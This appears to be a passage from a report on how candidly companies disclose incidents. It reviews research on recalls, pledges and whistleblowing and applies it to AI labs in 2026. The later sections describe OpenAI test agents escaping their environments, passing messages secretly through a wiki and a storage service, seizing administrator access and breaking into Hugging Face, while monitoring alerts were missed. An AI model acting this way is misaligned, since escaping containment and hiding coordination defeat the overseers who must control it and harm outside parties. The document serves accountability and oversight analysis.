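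An outside culprit can also encourage a company to disclose the culprit's role readily and its own much more slowly. Cruise told reporters about the hit-and-run driver but not about the dragging, and Boeing wrote about Lion Air's maintenance but not about its own software. Microsoft named the hackers in its first announcement but did not admit until the following March that it had not found the crash dump it had blamed for the loss of the key.

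The Motrin case shows that low stakes don't guarantee candor either. Nobody had died, and an ordinary recall of two batches of caplets would hardly have threatened a company as large as Johnson & Johnson. McNeil's managers still preferred to avoid the publicity, perhaps because they thought nobody would notice.

An observer should therefore give a company little credit for announcing that criminals or spies have attacked it, and more for admitting a fault of its own that outsiders were unlikely to discover. This matters especially for AI labs, because a lab whose own model causes an incident may have no attacker to blame. The Tylenol and FireEye cases are a poor guide to what a lab will do in that situation.

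Corrections are among the more useful admissions to look for, because they require a company to draw attention to its own mistake. They also happen in ordinary times, so outsiders can check a company's habits before a serious incident. But a company with no corrections on record may have been accurate all along or may have left its errors uncorrected. Microsoft's customers could not have told which was true in the winter of 2023. They found out because the Board could question Microsoft's staff and kept asking.

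## What studies of many companies find

Studies of hundreds or thousands of companies could show how often a signal goes with candor, which a handful of cases cannot. None of the main studies fully measures candor after a serious incident, because researchers need an outcome recorded for every company in the sample, such as how long a car maker takes to recall a faulty model, how much toxic waste a factory releases or how often shareholders sue. All of these are quite different from telling the truth after an accident, and that difference matters as much as the size of the effect.

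### Reputation and car recalls

Issuing a recall is fairly close to candor, because the manufacturer tells owners about a defect it may have known about for some time. Companies often anticipate a recall months or years before they announce it, according to Gao, Xie and colleagues. But the number of recalls is a poor measure of candor, because a recall can be interpreted in several ways. In their review of the research, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) list interpretations including a sign of low quality, an act of social responsibility and a disclosure of bad news.

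The delay before a recall is a better measure. In *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?*, Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues (2017) studied how long carmakers took to recall cars that the federal safety regulator had investigated. Carmakers took longer when the problem was more severe. Severity slowed them less if the brand had a strong reputation for reliability, so on this evidence a good reputation is a mildly favorable sign.

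But a company with a good reputation also has more to lose by admitting a defect. Buyers might forgive a maker they trust, or they might feel more let down by it. Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The liability of good reputation*, tested both ideas on American car recalls and found that makers with better reputations suffered more in the market. The difference was smaller when buyers had few substitutes for the car. The study did not examine whether anyone hid a defect, but a company that loses more by admitting one has more reason to delay.

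Other work on recalls suggests that managers respond to that kind of reason. *Before It's Too Late*, which combines a model of a profit-seeking manufacturer with data on cars, finds that a firm will consider delaying a recall if it notices the defect early or if media exposure would hurt sales more. Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame and colleagues found that one car maker's recall tends to set off a cluster of recalls by competitors, according to Newswise's *Automakers Delay Recalls*. Of the 3,117 recalls they studied, 73 percent came in clusters, and the stock market penalty for the first company to recall was up to 67 percent larger, according to Carlist.my's *Study Shows Manufacturers Delay Recalls Until They Can Do It Together*. The clusters don't prove that the followers had been delaying, because car makers share suppliers and one company's recall may prompt others to check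 the same part.

A good reputation may also protect managers from pressure to act. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (2022) found that the volume of news coverage influenced voluntary recalls of products with severe defects, but had less influence on manufacturers whose products the media rated highly. Reputation may also be worth less than executives suggest in speeches. Jovanovic, in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, used share-price reactions to recalls to estimate that reputation makes up 8.3 percent of a firm's value. In that model, a recall lowers the firm's value, which then climbs steadily until the next defect. A company facing a large bill for damages could rationally choose to protect its cash over its reputation.

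The relationship may not be steadily positive or negative. Rhee also studied American car recalls and found that makers with a middling reputation for quality had weaker motives to learn from defects than those with the best or worst reputations. All these studies also measure a reputation for building good cars, which may predict honesty as poorly as Boeing's reputation for airplanes did.

### Stated values

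*The Value of Corporate Values* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2011) found that 85 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, listed corporate values on their websites, and 70 percent claimed integrity or something close to it, such as honesty or transparency. In anonymous surveys at 197 of the companies, employees rated those that advertised integrity no higher on it than those that did not. Managers' answers showed no connection either, so the result can't be explained simply by good values failing to spread down from the top.

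The websites carried some information. Companies that spent more on research were more likely to advertise innovation, but their research spending was unrelated to whether they advertised integrity.

In a later version of the paper, *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2013), Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales checked whether companies that advertised integrity faced fewer class actions, the lawsuits in which groups of shareholders typically allege that a company misled them. Class actions are more closely related to candor than most outcomes are. The study found no relationship between advertised integrity and either class actions or profitability, but customers reported more satisfaction with companies that advertised integrity, perhaps because customers were the intended audience.

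Employees' ratings of integrity were more informative. The 2013 version covers 679 companies, whose staff rated from 1 to 5 whether management's actions match its words and whether management is honest and ethical in its business practices. A company one standard deviation (a typical gap between companies) above average on integrity was 0.19 standard deviations higher on Tobin's q, which compares a firm's market value with the value of its assets, and 0.09 higher on profitability. These differences are modest, and the causation may run the other way, since people think better of their bosses when business is good. The researchers tried to remove this effect by controlling for answers to unrelated statements, such as whether the workplace was physically safe, and the link remained.

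Employees' trust in their managers does not show that those managers will be frank with a regulator. The companies studied had also applied to be ranked as good employers, which companies with unhappy employees would be unlikely to do. In the same data, publicly traded companies scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private ones, although companies backed by venture capital showed no such drop.

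Ethical language in annual reports may be a bad sign. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Loughran, McDonald and Yun (2009) counted ethics-related words in the reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2006. Companies that used these words were more likely to face class actions, to score poorly on corporate governance and to sell products such as tobacco and alcohol. Taken literally, this gives talk of ethics a likelihood ratio below 1.

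Guiso and colleagues found no link between advertised integrity and class actions, so the two results conflict. The studies used different documents, and an annual report is a legal filing. A company that expects a lawsuit may add a paragraph about ethics on its lawyers' advice, so the wording may be a result of legal trouble rather than an early sign of it. The safer conclusion is that neither study gives any reason to trust a company more because it says it is ethical. Two of the researchers who counted the words in annual reports later joined a study of the public ethics documents of 350 large companies, which found that the language was becoming more moral in tone, according to the Mendoza College of Business. Johnson & Johnson's Credo would count as a document of this kind.

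### Voluntary programs

Joining a safety program commits a company to more than a web page does, and the American chemical industry has a long record against which to test whether joining is also a better sign of trustworthiness. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American industry's trade association created a program called Responsible Care in 1989, with ten principles and more than 100 management practices. One principle committed members to "report promptly to officials, employees, customers and the public" any information on chemical hazards.

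In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Federal law required the facilities to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, then gave a facility a bad score if it released more than expected for its size and line of business.

Firms with worse scores were more likely to be members, as were larger firms, firms that concentrated on chemicals and firms whose names business students recognized. The last three groups had more to gain from a better public image. Members then improved no faster than other firms. In the simpler statistical models, they improved more slowly relative to their sector. That gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the evidence that membership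 did no good is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and any member could have cited that fall as proof that the program was working.

Responsible Care members assessed their own progress once a year, without outside inspectors, and each member's chief executive signed the result. The association had never expelled anyone for falling short. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear industry's own safety body, which twice showed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

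The study relies on the companies' own reports, and King and Lenox concede that members may have looked dirtier than other firms because they reported their emissions more carefully. If so, the program attracted honest companies, and King and Lenox mistook careful reporting for higher emissions. They reduced this risk by using only chemicals that had been on the reporting list throughout, but they could not rule it out. They also did not test whether members kept the promise to report hazards promptly.

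Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Boeing's 2021 promise to build a compliance program resembles the less reliable commitments in all three respects, which are regulatory scrutiny, threat of punishment and past compliance.

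### Reporting one's own violations

A company that reports its own violation has at least once acted in a way similar to how an observer hopes it will act after an accident. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives or reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their legal compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted inspections away from those firms, and the improvement suggests that this decision was right.

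In an earlier, more guarded version of the work, Toffel and Short (2008) found that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but the evidence was strong only for those with clean compliance records. They found no such effect for facilities with poor records, so it is unclear how much weight to give a voluntary disclosure from a company with a bad history.

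Companies used the EPA's policy more for lapses in paperwork than for serious emissions. A habit of disclosing small failures is still some evidence about a company, and Cruise's incomplete reports on low-speed crashes suggest that the lack of this habit is too. But readily disclosing minor violations doesn't show that a company would disclose a serious one.

### Past misconduct

The best estimate of how well past conduct predicts future conduct comes from finance. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) covers every financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. Seven percent had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. An adviser who had offended before was five times as likely to offend as the average adviser.

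If the 7 percent of advisers with a record are five times as likely as average to offend, they commit roughly 35 percent of new offenses. Because new offenses are rare in any one year, finding a record on an adviser multiplies the odds of a new one by about five. A clean record is only mildly reassuring, since it reduces the odds by about 30 percent. Advisers with clean records still commit the other 65 percent of new offenses.

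The study covers individual advisers who mistreated clients, so it provides no direct evidence about companies that have had an accident. But some of its findings apply to whole firms. At some of the largest, more than 15 percent of advisers had misconduct records, and Egan and colleagues write in the version published in 2019 that firms that persistently engage in misconduct coexist with clean ones. About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hire many of them. Anyone examining a company's past should therefore look at where its managers used to work as well as at the company's own record.

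An offense also goes on a company's record only if someone catches it. In 2014, for example, Theranos had not yet voided any test results.

### Internal reporting

Many companies run hotlines where staff can report problems, often anonymously. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a 2018 summary of an earlier version of the study, they argued that heavy use of a hotline is a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early, rather than a sign that the company is in trouble.

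NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* reports that, in the 2018 figures, a company one standard deviation above average in its use of the reporting system had 6.9 percent fewer lawsuits over three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements. NAVEX sells these systems, so it has an interest in the result. It also describes executives who said their goal was to receive no reports. A company can easily achieve that by not telling employees that the hotline exists, so a low count of reports is hard to interpret, as is a short list of public disclosures.

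Fewer lawsuits could mean that a company fixed problems before anyone was hurt, or that it learned of them early enough to keep them quiet. Lawsuit data can't show which explanation is right. Hotline use is better evidence that a company will detect an incident than that it will disclose one. Cruise's leaders, for example, withheld what their staff had promptly reported.

### Incidents that companies kept quiet

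*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares cyberattacks that firms disclosed with attacks that they withheld until outsiders discovered them. Share prices fell by about 3.6 percent in the month a withheld attack was discovered, compared with 0.7 percent for a disclosed one. The researchers concluded that managers tend to disclose milder attacks and withhold more serious ones. They estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors already think there is about a 40 percent chance that one has happened.

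Part of the larger fall may be investors' punishment for the concealment itself, in which case the difference in severity between withheld and disclosed attacks is smaller than the prices imply. The sample can also include only concealments that were later discovered. But the conclusion agrees with the finding that car makers are slower to recall when a defect is severe. In both settings, the outcome measured is very close to candor, and companies are less forthcoming when the incident is more serious. An observer who has watched a company disclose ten small incidents should expect less candor from it after a large one.

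This research compares incidents, not the signals that companies gave beforehand, so it can't show which companies will stay silent. It does suggest that companies are more forthcoming when they expect outsiders to find out. A newer draft on cars also suggests this. In *Do multinationals discriminate?*, Geng and Shi (2024) conclude that car makers issue too few recalls in China, and in their model regulation and consumers' reactions are central to the decision to recall.

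### Ranking the signals

The signals below are ranked from most to least useful, based on the size of each effect, whether other studies found the same thing, and how closely the outcome resembles candor. Any such ranking is partly a judgment, because effects such as a fivefold risk of reoffending and a 6.9 percent fall in lawsuits are not on the same scale.

| Signal | What the evidence supports | Outcome measured |
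|---|---|---|
| Past misconduct | About five times the average risk of new misconduct (Egan and colleagues) | Treatment of clients |
| Close outside inspection | Companies keep their promises more often (Short and Toffel) | Compliance with air pollution law |
| Earlier voluntary disclosure | Better conduct later, most clearly after a clean record (Toffel and Short) | Compliance and pollution |
| Active use of a hotline | Somewhat fewer lawsuits and lower settlements (Stubben and Welch) | Legal trouble |
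| Reputation for quality | Mixed: less delay over severe defects, but a larger penalty for admitting them (Rhee and Haunschild) | Recalls |
| Pledges and stated values without verification | No benefit, and possibly a bad sign (King and Lenox; Loughran and colleagues) | Pollution and class actions |

Past misconduct ranks first partly because studies of other questions also found that it mattered. A bad record made facilities less likely to keep their promises, and it appeared to make their voluntary disclosures less meaningful. Unverified claims rank last, and that position is also fairly secure, because three research teams using websites, annual reports and pollution data all failed to find that such claims go with better conduct. The order in the middle could easily change. Employees' ratings of their company's integrity might belong there too, but researchers have tested them mainly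 against financial performance, and outsiders seldom have access to the survey results.

### From car makers and chemical plants to AI labs

There are too few frontier labs for this kind of study. Suppose that three of six labs are candid after an incident, and that three of the six had shown a certain signal beforehand. The two groups would be identical by chance one time in 20. Someone who checked ten unrelated signals of this kind would have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one that seemed to predict candor perfectly.

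The labs are also young. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so neither has the decades-long record of recalls, investigations and settlements that a car maker has. A clean record was only mildly reassuring among financial advisers, and it should be less reassuring when the record is short and the company has changed greatly in size and business since it began. The career histories of a lab's leaders may go back further than the lab's own record.

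Most of the research also depended on records that a government required companies to create. Car owners can complain to a federal regulator, and chemical plants must report their releases every year. King and Lenox wrote that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. The encouraging results on voluntary disclosure came from companies that a regulator could inspect and fine, and there is no reason to assume they would hold for companies that nobody can inspect or fine.

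The mechanisms in these studies may apply to AI labs better than the numbers do. A lab can make an unverified pledge as easily as a chemical company could, and it has the same reason as a car maker to hesitate before disclosing its worst incidents. Its position is harder in one respect, because a car maker can wait for a competitor to announce a recall and then announce its own with less damage, while a lab whose model causes a new kind of incident may have no competitor to follow.

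## What was on record about AI labs before their 2026 incidents

The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic can test the usual signs of trustworthiness only if the forecast comes before the outcome, because anyone who already knows how a lab behaved will find hints of it in the lab's past. This section therefore takes the position of an observer who, at the end of May 2026, wanted to predict how candid five frontier labs would be after a serious incident: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

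### Safety frameworks promised testing

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. All five labs had signed the pledge and published a framework by late 2025, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2025), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Having a framework therefore did not distinguish one lab from another.

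The labs' safety frameworks mostly covered what a lab would do before releasing a model. OpenAI's first framework allowed it to release a model only if the risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and to keep developing one only if the risk was "high" or lower. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, describes these rules along with outside testing, security measures and reports on people who misused its products, but it does not promise that OpenAI will report its own failures.

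The Future of Life Institute looked at five labs for a framework for reporting serious incidents and found none. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than its second level of protection. Google DeepMind aimed to alert authorities if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. Both statements concerned a model's capabilities rather than anything it had already done.

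OpenAI came closest to a promise about incidents in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to a voluntary questionnaire. It said it shared information about incidents "when appropriate", including through public posts about those "with broader impact". It gave no deadline and left itself to decide when sharing was appropriate, so it could have withheld almost any incident without breaking its word.

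By late May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* had a section on "critical safety incidents", including a part on external reporting. This was a better but weak sign, because a California law in force since January required large developers to explain how they would respond to such incidents.

Labs could also withdraw their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. In July, too late to inform this forecast, reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

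### What the two indexes measured

Two indexes gave outsiders a quick way to compare the labs. For the AI Safety Index, eight experts graded companies on evidence about 35 indicators. The Stanford-led *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether companies disclosed 100 specific facts about themselves and their main model. In December 2025, both indexes published their last scores before the incidents.

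| Lab | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, information sharing | Transparency Index, out of 100 | Transparency Index, monitoring after release, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | A- | 46 | 4 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | B | 35 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the Transparency Index) | C (2.08) | C | 41 | 3 |
| xAI | D (1.17) | C | 14 | 0 |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D- | 31 | 2 |

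Both indexes covered incident reporting, but neither gave it much weight. In the Safety Index it was one of ten indicators under information sharing, alongside others such as whether a lab had signed voluntary codes. The reviewers chose how to weight the indicators, so incident reporting has no separate grade. Anthropic earned an A- for information sharing even though the index had found no Anthropic framework for reporting serious incidents.

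The Transparency Index scored companies on whether they disclosed major security incidents and incidents of misuse. It had no question about misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The two incident questions were among seven on monitoring after release. OpenAI outscored Anthropic on those seven only because it published fuller terms for its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find flaws. The two labs must therefore have had the same score on each incident question, and Anthropic's 11-point lead in the total came from other questions.

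Wan and colleagues noticed that the large American labs clustered in the middle of the ranking. They suggested that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to earn a high one. If so, the scores partly measure how much effort a company puts into looking respectable, as with the job applicants in Spence's model who all get the same diploma.

Missed publications may be more informative, because they show what a lab did when disclosure was inconvenient. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google was late in publishing the safety documents for its Gemini 2.5 model and that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its commitments. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. These lapses count slightly against both companies, though publishing a document about a working product late is very different from concealing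 an accident.

### What staff could do with a concern

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated January 12, 2026, forbids retaliation and lets staff report problems anonymously. It also lets them go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI first, and it links to the California attorney general's hotline.

The policy treats safety concerns less formally than misconduct. When someone reports misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of safety policy, investigators gather documents, interview people and normally send an update within 30 days. When someone reports a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can take the concern to a committee of the board, but the policy specifies that this process is not a formal investigation. The process may suit an honest disagreement about a risky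 launch, but it is less suited to an undisclosed incident, because the "right decision makers" may be the people who decided to keep the incident quiet.

The policy also lists leaks to the media as misconduct. Its general protection for outside reporting covers reports to public authorities, but not to journalists or independent researchers. An appendix notes that European law sometimes protects people who go public. An employee could therefore safely tell the government about a hidden incident, but the public would learn of it only if the government acted or published something.

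OpenAI's 2026 policy was a clear improvement, but staff still had reason for caution. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, by threatening to take away equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped those terms only after the report.

Less was public about the other labs. Anthropic had described its whistleblowing policy to the Future of Life Institute and promised to publish it, and Google DeepMind had shared details of its own. The institute's reviewers urged Meta to introduce transparent protections for whistleblowers, and gave both Meta and xAI a D for governance and accountability.

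### How the labs had handled earlier incidents

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024, about 15 months later. According to the newspaper, executives had reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The intrusion may well have been minor, but people outside OpenAI could not judge that until the newspaper reported it.

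OpenAI was much quicker in March 2023, when a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The company took ChatGPT offline and published an explanation within the week. Users had already seen the fault, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret.

On February 10, 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on February 26 that an automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). According to her letter, human reviewers then considered whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, she wrote, because the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

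That decision is poor evidence about candor, since OpenAI made it eight months before the attack and had to weigh its users' privacy. Its behavior after the attack is more relevant. OpenAI contacted the police, but the public learned about the banned account from the Wall Street Journal about ten days later. The provincial government said OpenAI employees met one of its officials on other business the day after the shooting and did not mention the account. Similarly, Cruise met California's DMV the day after its crash to discuss expanding its fleet.

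O'Leary admitted in the letter that OpenAI would have reported the account under its newer rules, and that the attacker had opened a second account despite a system meant to catch banned users who return. OpenAI found the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then told the police. The company deserves some credit for putting this in writing, although Canadian ministers had called it to a meeting two days earlier and the police already knew.

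Google and Meta had longer records than the younger labs. In March 2018 Google found a bug that had exposed private profile data on its social network, Google+. It told users that October, when the Wall Street Journal reported the bug and an internal memo warning that disclosure would attract regulators. Yet after the 2009 cyberattacks, Google had been the only company willing to blame China publicly. Facebook, as Meta was then called, learned in 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained users' data, but the scale became widely known only through press reports in 2018. It later paid $100 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had presented such misuse to investors as hypothetical. These cases are old and involved different products and managers, so they are weaker evidence than a lab's recent conduct.

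The records of Anthropic and xAI consisted mostly of faults that users could see. In September 2025, after weeks of complaints, Anthropic published a detailed account of three bugs that had made its models' answers worse. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Within about two days, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions and promised to start publishing those instructions. Neither case showed what the company would do about a failure that only its own staff had noticed.

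### What the law required

Three sets of rules on AI incidents existed by May 2026, but only two applied.

| Rules | Status at the end of May 2026 | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |
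| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | In use since August 2025, with fines under the underlying law possible from August 2026 | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |

Measure 9.3 of the code's safety and security chapter sets the EU deadlines, which run from when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a cyberattack or a model copying itself out of the company's control. It has ten days for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental-rights law. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

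OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed all of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had declined to sign. The EU's AI Act still requires any company offering one of the most powerful models in Europe to report serious incidents "without undue delay", so Meta has to report them even though it did not commit to the code's deadlines.

SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is death or injury resulting from unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or from their theft or alteration. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The third is death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. The fourth, which doesn't require harm, is a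 model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

An event with no measurable harm can therefore fall outside both sets of rules. Suppose an AI agent goes beyond its task and posts thousands of messages on an abandoned website. Nobody is hurt, no important system fails and no data is stolen, so none of the EU's categories clearly applies. California's fourth category might apply, but only if the agent had deceived its developer and the episode pointed to a danger on the scale of 50 casualties. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* identified this gap in the EU code after OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki in 2026.

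The same distinction appears outside the law. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classifies a warning about future models as a "hazard" because no harm had occurred. Lawmakers have a practical reason to use harm as the test, since labs see models misbehave constantly and reports of every case would overwhelm a small agency. But a harmless escape can reveal the same fault as a harmful one. American aviation rules account for this by requiring operators to notify investigators immediately of a flight-control malfunction, even if the airplane lands safely.

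Even reports required by law would usually have stayed private. Under the EU code, reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. California exempts the reports it receives from public-records requests and will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware also oversaw OpenAI. They had obtained safety and security commitments from it when it restructured in 2025, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring. But if an attorney general depends on the company to report an incident, this oversight has the same weakness as that of the FAA's training group, which relied on Boeing for information.

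A lab's attitude to such laws was also a sign of its trustworthiness. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, whereas OpenAI had opposed an earlier California bill in 2024, partly because it required labs to report incidents. A lab gives up more by supporting a binding rule than by making a voluntary promise, so this difference favored Anthropic, but only modestly, because the reporting duty that finally passed was narrow and the reports were confidential.

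### The forecast at the end of May 2026

Taken one at a time, the signals implied quite different forecasts.

| Signal | Forecast it implied | Weight it deserved |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation, as measured by the two indexes | Anthropic most candid, OpenAI and Google DeepMind next, Meta and xAI least | Low, because incident reporting barely affected the scores |
| Safety frameworks | No difference among the labs, and no prompt public reports | Low as a reason for trust |
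| Past conduct | Quick explanations of faults that users could see, and long silences about hidden ones, at OpenAI, Google and Meta; little evidence on Anthropic and xAI | Highest, though based on few cases |
| Protection for staff | Concerns at OpenAI would reach managers and perhaps regulators, but the public only through leaks | Moderate |
| Outside oversight and legal duties | Timely private reports of cyberattacks and serious harm, and no required report of most harmless misbehavior | High for regulators, low for the public |
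| Support for binding rules | Anthropic somewhat more candid than OpenAI | Low to moderate |

An observer who gave most weight to past conduct should have expected OpenAI to respond quickly if its model harmed another company that could publicize the harm. If only OpenAI's staff knew about an incident, the best guess was that executives would learn of it early, judge it minor and say nothing publicly until a journalist contacted them. The observer should have been somewhat more hopeful about Anthropic, but less confident, because outsiders had never seen it handle a serious failure that it could have hidden. The older cases suggested that Google DeepMind and Meta, like OpenAI, would stay silent about hidden faults. The forecast for xAI was little more than a guess, since its low scores measured how little it published in ordinary times.

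## OpenAI's disclosures about its agents in 2026

At the end of May 2026, OpenAI's record suggested that it would quickly explain a failure that the victim could publicize, but would probably say nothing about one that only its own staff knew of. Three incidents soon tested that forecast. In May and June, OpenAI agents used a dormant German wiki to pass thousands of messages to each other. On June 19, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

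The time between OpenAI learning of an episode and the public hearing about it ranged from one day to more than two months across the three episodes. Its public signals barely changed between them, with the same policy for staff who raised concerns and the same scores on the two indexes. This suggests that such signals do not determine how candid a company is.

### How OpenAI learned that it had attacked Hugging Face

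The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in response to its own break-in, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this exchange is how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

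OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day and the public on July 21, much faster than Cruise's 22 days and Microsoft's 25. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public and held evidence pointing to OpenAI. OpenAI deserves more credit for its speed than for volunteering the information, because it could not have expected to stay anonymous for long.

OpenAI could have detected the problem much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving each other messages on a server meant to supply them with software. On June 27, an alert led responders to the same kind of activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.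 On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests on July 7, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Outsiders know all this because OpenAI published it in a technical report on August 26. The company also admitted in the report that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. OpenAI could have left out the on-call staff's advice to protect its image, since few outsiders could have discovered it.

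### What the first accounts left out

In its announcement of July 21, OpenAI (2026) accepted that its models had carried out the attack, called the incident unprecedented and described its findings as preliminary. It did not mention that the agents had been working together, although the day before, its responders had disabled 311 storage areas that the agents were using to communicate. Its updates on July 28 and 29 didn't mention the communication either. OpenAI first disclosed the agents' secret message board on August 5, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

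The omission mattered because hundreds of agents organizing an attack pose a different kind of danger from one agent breaking out of a test. OpenAI may not have understood the scale of the cooperation within a day. That excuse is weaker for the July updates, but a 15-day delay is still short compared with Boeing's or Microsoft's.

The updates also corrected OpenAI's initial statement that a "pre-release model" took part, which had suggested a product that customers would soon be using. On July 28 OpenAI explained that this was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The August report added that agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on July 19. This did not contradict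 the July 28 statement, which concerned only Hugging Face, but a customer reassured by that statement would have wanted to know about this other model too.

OpenAI's August report was 37 pages long and mostly about security and training. OpenAI described what the on-call staff decided on June 27 but not why, and wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained of a "distinct lack of self-reflection", especially about decision making and safety culture. This criticism is fair to the report's account of the company's conduct, but less fair to its account of what the agents did.

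### The terms given to outside investigators

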